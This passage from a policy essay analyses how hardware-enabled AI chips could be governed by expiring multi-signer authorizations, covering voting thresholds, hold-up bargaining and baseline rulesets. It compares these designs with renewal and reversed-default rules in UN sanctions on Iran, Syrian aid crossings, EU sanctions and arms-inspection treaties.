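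With a week of grace, the 3-of-3 rule is as safe from accidental halts as 2 of 3 is without it, and any one signer can still cause a halt. The two-week figures assume that the chip tracks each signer's latest signature separately. If all three signatures have to be on the same weekly message, the chance of a lapse under 3 of 3 is about 4%. Signing weekly with a week of grace also causes fewer accidental halts than signing monthly, and usually stops the chips sooner. The week of grace doesn't help if a lost key or a war keeps a signer from signing for more than two weeks.

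The overlap gives everyone a week's warning. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests something similar for states that bind their own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time. They could promise to renew before the old commitment ran out, so that others would notice if one seemed ready to leave. A warning would let hospitals and companies save their work and give the signers time to settle a dispute. But it would also give a developer a week to finish a dangerous training run or copy a model to older machines that the halt doesn't reach.

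None of these schedules works well against a danger that the signers must stop within three days. If the danger appears at a random moment, the chance that authorization expires within those three days is 43% with a one-week term, 10% with a one-month term and 3% with a three-month term. With the two-week overlap, the chance is zero unless a signer has already refused to renew for some other reason.

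Very short license terms also make more work for owners, because someone has to bring each new license into data centers that are cut off from the internet for security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so that licenses could enter automatically without letting secrets out.

### Rules that expire every three months

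Aarne and Petrie's scheme, described earlier, applies expiry dates to rules instead of to a simple permission to run. A rule might forbid chips from training a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. Smaller countries might share a signer, which the scheme calls an "approver".

Every approver must sign new rules, so that the rules change only when there is international agreement about a risk and no group can use them to pursue its own politics. But this means the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. The more approvers there are, the more risk the most tolerant one is likely to accept, and the longer negotiations take.

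Each version expires after about three months because an owner who disliked an update could otherwise refuse to install it. The first versions might last only a month so that the designers could fix bugs quickly. Terms could grow longer as the software became stable, and shorter again if AI began to change faster.

Aarne and Petrie also consider voluntary updates, with chips reporting which version they run and states retaliating against owners who fall behind. This could work in some cases, but a state could secretly delay an update until everyone else had installed it. That state would then be the only one able to do what the new rules forbid, at least for a while.

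If negotiations over new rules fail, a majority can extend the current ones, so no single approver can lock every chip or demand concessions in exchange for its signature.

Under Buterin's rule, disagreement stops the chips, but when the old rules can be extended, disagreement usually leaves them in force for another term. With three approvers, a single approver that sees a new danger can neither tighten the rules nor stop the chips. At the error rates used for the three signers earlier, all three would agree to a needed restriction 34% of the time. Two approvers could stop the chips by refusing an extension, and at least two would refuse 78% of the time when there was danger and 10% of the time when there was none.

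Two worried approvers who can't persuade the third have to choose between rules they consider unsafe and a complete lock. If they expect the lock to be very damaging, they may keep extending rules that none of the three would choose today.

### Other ways to change the rules

The main alternative to approvers is a k-of-n vote, though Aarne and Petrie expect major states to hold out for a veto, for the reasons discussed under weighted voting. A k-of-n rule also needs safeguards against its own members, because an update can change the list of who may sign the next one. If 10 of 15 votes can approve any update, ten members can remove the other five. The founders could require all 15 signatures to change the list, but then a lost key could not be replaced, because replacing it would require a signature from that key.

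*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes different thresholds for different updates. Rewriting the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a number within a fixed range would need fewer signatures. For example, all three approvers could agree to keep the limit on training runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and let any two of them move it within that range. The most permissive approver would have a say over the range but couldn't block every response to new evidence.

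Another option is to drop majority extension and accept that any single approver can stop the industry. AI development would then need the consent of all the major parties, which Aarne and Petrie say could be justified because its consequences might be global and even threaten human survival. They think this would be easier to accept if a lapse stopped only research and not the AI services people depend on.

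The rules could also be allowed to loosen but never tighten, which Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet. Making updates voluntary could be enough, since owners would install only the ones that let them do more. The chips would not need regular signatures, so nobody could hold them hostage or introduce an abusive rule later.

The first rules in a ratchet would have to be strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine an AI disaster that convinces governments of the risk but leaves them unsure how far it extends. The rules could then ban all computing jobs above a moderate size and add exceptions as evidence of safety accumulated. The new chips might go first to data centers that only run approved models.

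A ratchet cannot forbid anything it has already allowed, so it can't serve as an emergency switch. It also can't force owners to repair a security flaw. A fixed size limit would weaken as algorithms improved, as it would in MIRI's draft treaty.

### What may run after expiry

A chip can keep running with reduced functions or performance when its authorization lapses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one option in which chips send regular reports and lose some functions if no confirmation arrives in time. The RAND scheme that cuts performance to 1% works similarly. Ansari notes that that scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that makes some chip features available only under license.

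A *baseline ruleset* is more selective. It would permanently allow some kinds of computation, whatever the signers decided. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares it to a bill of rights and describes two kinds of permitted use:

- Small groups of chips could run anything, as long as their connections to the outside were too slow for them to join a larger cluster.
- Larger groups could run jobs that an authority had approved in advance, such as a particular model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation.

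The baseline makes a mistaken halt less harmful, which should make signers more willing to refuse to renew. Suppose a signer considers a missed halt and a mistaken one equally bad, so it refuses when the chance of danger is above 50%. If the baseline cuts the harm of a mistaken halt to a quarter and still stops the danger, the signer should refuse when that chance is above 20%.

According to Aarne and Petrie, a generous baseline could even make majority extension unnecessary, because expiry would no longer be a disaster. States might also accept k-of-n voting more readily if they could fall back on the baseline when they lost a vote. Major powers would still object to losing frontier research indefinitely.

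The founders would have to get the baseline right at the start. A baseline that allows too much limits what the signers can achieve, while one that allows too little hardly differs from a complete lock. Nobody can force owners to update the baseline, so any flaw remains on every chip whose owner prefers to keep it. Permanent approval of a model is also risky, because people may discover what the model can do only long after its release. Aarne and Petrie consider all this too difficult for early versions of the hardware.

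### Refusing to sign for a price

A signer whose signature is essential can demand something in return for it. This is *hold-up*, and Buterin's rule allows it every week.

A standard formula by the mathematician John Nash gives a rough estimate of the price. It divides the gains from a deal so that each party ends up equally far above what it would have had without one. Suppose the three signers answer to the United States, China and the rest of the world, and a week of running chips is worth 72 to the first, 10 to the second and 18 to the third, roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimates of their compute. Each would end up with a third of the total, or 33.3. China would receive 23.3 a week for its signature and the rest of the world 15.3. The United States would pay both, a total of 38.6, which is more than half of what its chips are worth.

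The less a signer would lose from a halt, the more it can demand. If running chips were worth nothing to China, it could demand 30 a week. If it would gain 10 from a halt because its rivals would lose their lead, it could demand almost 37. These figures are probably too high, because real governments can't trade benefits this smoothly and a signer that caused a long halt would risk sanctions or worse. But a signer could also demand things that are hard to value, such as access to a rival's best models.

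In *d/acc*, Buterin argues that any limits should apply equally to everyone. This answers the complaint that a halt might single out one country, but the same limits would still hurt some countries more than others. He doesn't explain how to handle a signer that demands something in return for its signature. Requiring one of the three signers to have no military ties might help if that signer also had no national interest, though the other two could still bargain.

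Aarne and Petrie respond by proposing that a majority of approvers can extend the authorization, so a single approver has little leverage by refusing. They offer no real remedy for two approvers who hold out against the third, but they note that some people might welcome the pressure if it led to more safety or a fairer division of AI's benefits.

Elsewhere in their report, Aarne and Petrie treat such leverage as a possible purpose of the hardware. If each bloc could disable much of the others' compute, countries that had fallen behind could press the leaders to slow down or share their technology. The hope is that they would rarely have to use this power. Whether hold-up is a flaw depends on what countries demand, and the chips would work the same way whether the demand was for safety tests or trade concessions.

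Extension works less well against a state that has secretly broken the lock on its own chips. Extension keeps that state from disabling everyone else's chips, but repairing the flaw requires a new version, which every approver must sign, so the cheating state can block the repair. The others would then keep running their chips under rules that no longer bind the cheating state. Letting a majority approve security repairs would help if the approvers could agree on which changes are repairs and which are new rules.

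Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of such a break could make enforced rules unacceptable to important states. They lean toward agreements in which chips are used only to verify past activity, since the other side could then respond immediately to a violation. Such agreements would avoid hold-up because they would not include a remote switch.

### Signing without looking

Signers could also fail in the opposite way, by approving every renewal out of habit. If renewals were weekly, a signer would approve 520 in ten years, and perhaps one of them would matter.

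Suppose a signer that studies the evidence recognizes a dangerous week 80% of the time, as in the first example, and a signer that doesn't always signs. The table shows how the chance of a halt in a dangerous week depends on how often each signer studies the evidence.

| How often each signer studies the evidence | Halt under 3 of 3 | Halt under 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 99.2% | 89.6% |
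| Half of the weeks | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| One week in ten | 22.1% | 1.8% |

Inattention does much more damage under a 2-of-3 rule than under 3 of 3, because two signers have to notice the same danger in the same week to stop the chips. Under 3 of 3, any one signer can stop them, so the signers could take turns looking closely. If each had the staff for four thorough reviews a year and they staggered the dates, there would be a review every month.

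A signer might also automate its signature to avoid accidental lapses. If its computer signs every week unless the council votes to stop it, a halt again requires a vote. Suppose seven members want to sign, five want to refuse and three are absent. The chips stop if the council needs eight votes to sign, but they keep running if it needs eight votes to stop the computer from signing. The hardware is the same in both cases, so a treaty meant to make inaction stop the chips would have to regulate how signers decide as well as what the chips check.

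Neither Buterin nor Aarne and Petrie, in their analysis of signing rules, address the possibility that approval becomes routine. Aarne and Petrie's three-month terms would leave more time to study each renewal than weekly signatures would, but extensions could become just as routine.

### Research chips and service chips

Aarne and Petrie suggest stopping research but not services, which conflicts with Buterin's all-or-nothing signature. In their version, chips for research and development would need fresh approval, while chips that run finished models for users would follow a baseline ruleset. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that if authorities approved the most popular models as safe, most service chips might never need an operating license.

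This makes a refusal easier to bear and hold-up less profitable. If services make up three quarters of the chips' value to each signer, a halt puts only the remaining quarter at stake, and every payment in the bargaining example falls to a quarter of its size.

The separation also defeats much of Buterin's purpose, which is to cut the world's compute by 90–99%. If governed chips supply 95% of that compute and half of them keep running to serve users, a halt leaves 52.5% of the world's compute in use. Even a 90% cut would let the founders exempt only about 5% of governed chips.

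Exemptions also create the problem the shared signature was meant to prevent. Every government would have a reason to describe its laboratories as service centers, and armed forces could claim their systems were too critical to stop. Services are also hard to separate from research, because research involves running models. Aarne and Petrie themselves point out that a state with more computing power could use it to run AI research assistants, which would find better algorithms even under a cap on training.

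The better design depends on the danger. If a laboratory is about to train a model that nobody knows how to control, stopping research chips may be enough, and signers will be more willing to agree to that if hospitals and banks keep their AI services. If the dangerous system is already running on service chips, only a general halt would cover it.

Founders could give each kind of chip its own shared signature. Research chips might need approval from two of three signers, and service chips from only one. At the error rates used above, a real danger would lead the signers to halt research 78% of the time but services only 34% of the time. Needless interruptions of services would be rare, but a runaway system that was already serving users would keep running unless all three signers refused at the same time.

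## How reversed defaults have worked in international bodies

Governments have sanctioned states, opened aid routes and planned inspections under rules that set what happens if they can't agree. No government has yet voted on whether global AI compute may keep running.

| Measure | What happens without a decision | Smallest group that can bring this about |
|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions relief for Iran, after a formal complaint | Sanctions return | 1 permanent member of the Security Council |
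| UN aid deliveries into Syria without its government's consent | Authorization ends | 1 permanent member of the Security Council |
| EU freeze on Russian central bank assets, until December 2025 | Freeze ends | 1 of 27 states |
| Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | Inspection goes ahead | 11 of 41 council members |
| On-site inspection for nuclear tests | No inspection | 22 of 51 council members |
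| Oil sharing in a supply crisis | Sharing begins | Enough members to deny a special majority |

### The return of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. If it later broke the agreement, Russia or China could have vetoed any resolution to punish it. Security Council Resolution 2231, which put the agreement into effect, got around this by making the Council vote on relief instead:

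1. A country that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president does.
3. If the Council hasn't adopted that resolution 30 days after the notification, the old sanctions apply again.

A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, so the United States, Britain and France could each defeat relief alone.

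Britain, France and Germany started this process, known as snapback, on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a draft by China and Russia to extend the agreement's timetable by six months failed by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

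Relief received four votes, so it would have failed even if no state had a veto. The reversed default still decided the result. New sanctions would have needed nine votes, the same number that opposed relief, but Russia and China would have vetoed them.

The United States had tried and failed to use the same rule five years earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) recounts that the United States started the process in August 2020 and declared the sanctions restored a month later, although it had left the nuclear agreement in 2018. The remaining participants and the Council's president replied that a country outside the agreement had no right to complain under it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres declined to act while the matter was uncertain, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in 2021. The Council adopted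 no resolution to continue sanctions relief in either 2020 or 2025, but the results differed because most governments accepted the European complaint after rejecting the American one.

Russia, China and Iran reject the 2025 result too. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," the Russian delegate told the Council. In a letter of 18 October 2025, the three governments argued that the Europeans had stopped keeping their own commitments and had skipped steps in the agreement's dispute procedure. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule that day, and the old sanctions ended with it.

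This has badly weakened enforcement. The Security Council committee that oversees the sanctions on Iran had no chair in 2026, because members couldn't agree on who should lead the Council's committees. In March the United States, as that month's Council president, took over the chair's duties and proposed a draft report, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In April the UN Secretariat put forward eight experts to monitor violations, but diplomats say China and Russia rejected them all. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the experts' mandate for a year. It had 11 votes in favor and two abstentions, The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports.

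Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every state, but its ambassador conceded that losing the experts will make the Council's work harder (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*). The United States now wants a separate multinational panel to do the monitoring (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). It also claims that Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armored vehicles in late 2025.

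Resolution 2231 reversed the default only for the sanctions on Iran, so nine votes against relief were enough to bring them back, even though 11 votes were not enough to keep the experts. Governed chips could lock without a committee having to act. But a chip council would still need inspectors to look for broken locks and hidden data centers. If the inspectors' mandate needed an ordinary renewal, one state with a veto could end the inspections while the halt formally stayed in force.

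### Who gains from an expiry date

Resolution 2231 gave an advantage to the states that preferred the fallback. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) studies the same effect in laws that expire on a set date unless the legislature renews them. Supporters of such a law have to gather the votes again to keep it, while a permanent law stays until its opponents have the votes to repeal it. Anyone whose consent the supporters need for renewal can ask for something in return. Gersen still favors temporary laws for newly recognized risks, because legislators can use what they have learned by the next vote.

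An example shows how much an expiry date can change a bargain. Suppose three signers must agree on how much of the world's governed compute may run next year. Two want 100%, the third wants 30%, and each prefers whatever level is closest to its own ideal.

- If the chips keep running unless all three agree on a limit, the first two refuse any limit and all the chips run.
- If the chips stop unless all three agree, the third signer accepts anything up to 60%, which is as far from its ideal as a complete halt. The other two get 60% if they make the only offer, but just 30% if the third signer makes it.

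A signer whose ideal was 10% would accept no more than 20%. The closer a member's ideal is to the fallback, the more that member can get from the others.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, a later article on the same subject, concludes that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply after expiry, and on whether certain key legislators can accept it, rather than on the temporary policy itself. In the chip example, that permanent policy is either unlimited computing or a halt.

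An expiry date can also press the holder of a power to use it. The right to restore the sanctions on Iran was due to end on 18 October 2025, and the process takes 30 days, so the Europeans had to start it by mid-September or lose the right. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. They judged that Iran had not done so and let the process run. A chip council whose power to order a halt was about to expire might likewise act on evidence it would otherwise have spent longer checking.

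### An aid route that closed

In 2014 the Security Council authorized UN aid convoys to enter rebel-held parts of Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's permission. Each authorization lasted a fixed time, and renewing it required nine votes and no veto. Russia, the government's ally, wanted the government to control the aid, so it had less to fear from a lapse than the other members.

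Russia used each expiry date to get a smaller program. The Council cut the four crossings to two in January 2020 and to one, Bab al-Hawa, that July. It later shortened the authorization from a year to six months, a change that The National (2023) attributes to Russian pressure.

The authorization ran out on 10 July 2023, and the Council voted on two drafts the next day. A draft from Brazil and Switzerland to keep Bab al-Hawa open for nine months won 13 votes, with China abstaining, but Russia vetoed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*. Russia's own draft, for six months, received two votes in favor, three against and ten abstentions, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023). Russia also ruled out a short extension to allow more talks, according to PBS's *UN ends aid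 to northwest Syria from Turkey after Security Council fails to renew approval*.

In the model used for the three signers, a member that accepts six months but not nine would ideally want between three and four and a half months. This roughly describes Russia's position, because Russia also wanted more aid to cross the front lines from government territory. Each side may also have expected the other to give way.

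The lapse gave Russia much of what it wanted. Within days, the Syrian government offered its own permission for the UN to use Bab al-Hawa, and convoys resumed on 19 September after negotiations over the conditions. The other members had lost ten weeks of deliveries through that crossing, and the Syrian government now decided whether the crossing stayed open.

In a renewal vote on chips, the signer that would lose least from a halt would be in Russia's position. It could use each expiry date to get tighter limits or shorter terms. Those limits would depend more on how little that signer needed its chips than on how dangerous AI had become.

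### The EU's six-month votes

The EU's sanctions on Russia have the opposite default from a renewal vote on chips, because a lapse lifts the restriction, as it would with a halt that ends unless every member agrees to extend it. From 2022, all 27 EU states had to agree every six months to keep the Russian central bank's assets frozen, according to SIEPS, a Swedish institute for research on European policy. One refusal could have released about €210 billion.

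Hungary used these votes to obtain concessions. In January 2025, it held up renewal of the economic sanctions until the European Commission issued a statement on protecting Hungary's energy supplies. Two months later, it agreed to renew the sanctions on individuals after the EU removed four people from a list of more than 2,400 people and organizations.

These concessions were small, given that Hungary could have ended the sanctions altogether. Hungary relied on the other members for money and for votes on other matters, so letting the sanctions lapse would have hurt it considerably. Signers of a chip authorization could demand more if they relied less on one another.

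The renewals have been much more reliable than you would expect under a unanimity rule. The EU has renewed its main economic sanctions, which date from 2014, more than 20 times in a row. If each of 27 governments independently had a 1% chance of refusing each time, all of them would agree in 76% of votes, and the chance of 20 renewals in a row would be about 0.4%. The governments clearly did not decide independently. Those that objected threatened to refuse and then settled.

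The other governments still took the threat seriously enough to remove it. On 12 December 2025 they moved the freeze to a new legal basis, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025) therefore presents the freeze as a response to "serious economic difficulties" caused by Russia. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation, and the other 25 states passed it.

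The EU's freeze on Russian central bank assets no longer has an expiry date, so a single government can't end it by refusing to renew it. NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025), citing Reuters, explains that the EU also hoped to reassure Belgium, whose support it wanted for a loan to Ukraine based on the frozen money. The change covered only the central bank's assets, and the EU's other sanctions still had to be renewed every six months.

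Using Article 122 for the freeze carries legal and political risks. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, calls the freeze temporary but possibly indefinite and expects legal challenges. The Swedish summary from SIEPS warns that states strongly opposed to the move could block other decisions that need unanimity, and that Article 122 allows little democratic control. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy and therefore exceeds the EU's powers under that article. It adds that this could make it harder to use the assets as security for the €90 billion loan to Ukraine that the EU agreed that month.

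A majority on a chip council could not use a legal argument to get around a holdout. A chip that checks for three signatures would stay locked without them, even if 25 governments had a legal argument for running it. The founders would have to build any way around a holdout into the chips beforehand, as Aarne and Petrie do by letting a majority extend the old rules.

### Inspections that nobody has ordered

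The EU's renewals came up every six months whether or not anyone wanted a vote. Snapback starts only when a government files a complaint, and international inspections also happen only when a government requests them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member state. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours to reject the request as "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. The inspection therefore goes ahead if any 11 members do not vote to reject it.

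Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an inspection needs yes votes from at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members can prevent one by not voting. If 40% of the members of each treaty's council support an inspection and the rest vote against it, the chemical weapons inspection goes ahead but the nuclear test inspection does not. The two rules give opposite results whenever support is between about 27% and 59%.

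The difference is also large in a council of 15 states with the earlier rates of 70% for recognizing danger and 20% for false alarms.

| Rule, scaled to 15 states | Inspection when there is danger | Inspection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless 12 object | 99.99% | 35% |
| Goes ahead if 9 approve | 87% | 0.08% |

A needless inspection does much less harm than a needless halt, so a chip council could reasonably let four states order an inspection but require more votes for a halt. The inspection would also give members new evidence before they voted on a halt.

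Neither rule has led to an inspection. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and eight of them never ratified it while Russia withdrew its ratification. The chemical weapons rule has applied for almost 30 years, but no member has requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one risks exposing its intelligence sources, finding nothing and facing an inspection in return. The rule may still deter cheating, since a violator can't count on a few allies to block an inspection. But the lack of requests doesn't show that it does, because governments may simply be afraid to use the rule.

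No one has to make an accusation to trigger a renewal vote on chips, because the signers have to decide on every signing date. But a signer that refused to renew would have to defend its decision to everyone whose chips had stopped, so governments might be as reluctant to refuse as they have been to request inspections.

### Oil sharing

The founders of the International Energy Agency (IEA) wanted to prevent a few members from blocking its response to an oil shortage. During the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, some European governments had been reluctant to share oil with the Netherlands, which the exporters had singled out. Under the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* of 1974, the IEA's staff determine whether its members have lost, or will soon lose, at least 7% of their normal oil supply. If so, the members must cut their consumption and share the remaining oil, unless a special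 majority of the Governing Board votes against these measures.

The IEA never used this plan in its first 50 years. The Iranian revolution of 1979 cut members' supplies by less than 7%, so the plan was not triggered, even though the price of oil more than doubled. In later crises, including those of 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022, members released oil from their emergency stocks instead. These releases required unanimous agreement, which the sharing plan was meant to avoid.

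Five days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the members of the International Energy Agency unanimously agreed to release about 60 million barrels of oil. High oil prices hurt nearly all of them, and each kept control over its own stocks. A halt would divide the members of a chip council much more, because some would lose a leading industry while others gained time to catch up.

An automatic rule can fail to respond to the crisis it was written for. The sharing plan's rule measured lost barrels, but the damage in 1979 came mostly from higher prices. A fixed limit on training runs could likewise miss a dangerous model built with better algorithms. A weekly renewal vote avoids this problem because signers can refuse to renew for any reason.

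Governments' choice to release stocks also suggests that they prefer limited measures they control to a drastic one that takes effect automatically. Members of a chip council might likewise act sooner if they could stop research chips without stopping services.

### Limits of the analogy

Six rules are too few to show how often reversed defaults work, and they are not a random sample. These cases attract attention because the rule was unusual or something went wrong. A list of well-known failures makes expiry dates seem more dangerous than they usually are. The Security Council renews many peacekeeping and sanctions mandates every year with little trouble, and even the Syrian aid authorization lasted nine years before a veto ended it.

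The governments in these cases also had less to lose by refusing than a signer would under Buterin's scheme. Those that restored the sanctions on Iran gave up little, and Russia lost little when the Syrian crossing closed. A signer that refused under Buterin's scheme would usually stop its own side's chips too, so refusals should be rarer.

Governments, banks and customs officers had to carry out these defaults, and when governments disagreed about what the rule meant, as they did over Iran, each followed its own interpretation. A governed chip would enforce its default in hardware by checking only for signatures, so a legal argument about whether a signer had the right to refuse could not keep it running.

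That would make a halt harder to ignore, but it would also leave fewer ways to fix a bad outcome. The Syrian government reopened Bab al-Hawa by giving its consent, and the EU used another treaty article before a veto could release Russia's money. Deadlocked signers of a chip authorization would have no similar alternative unless the founders had provided one.
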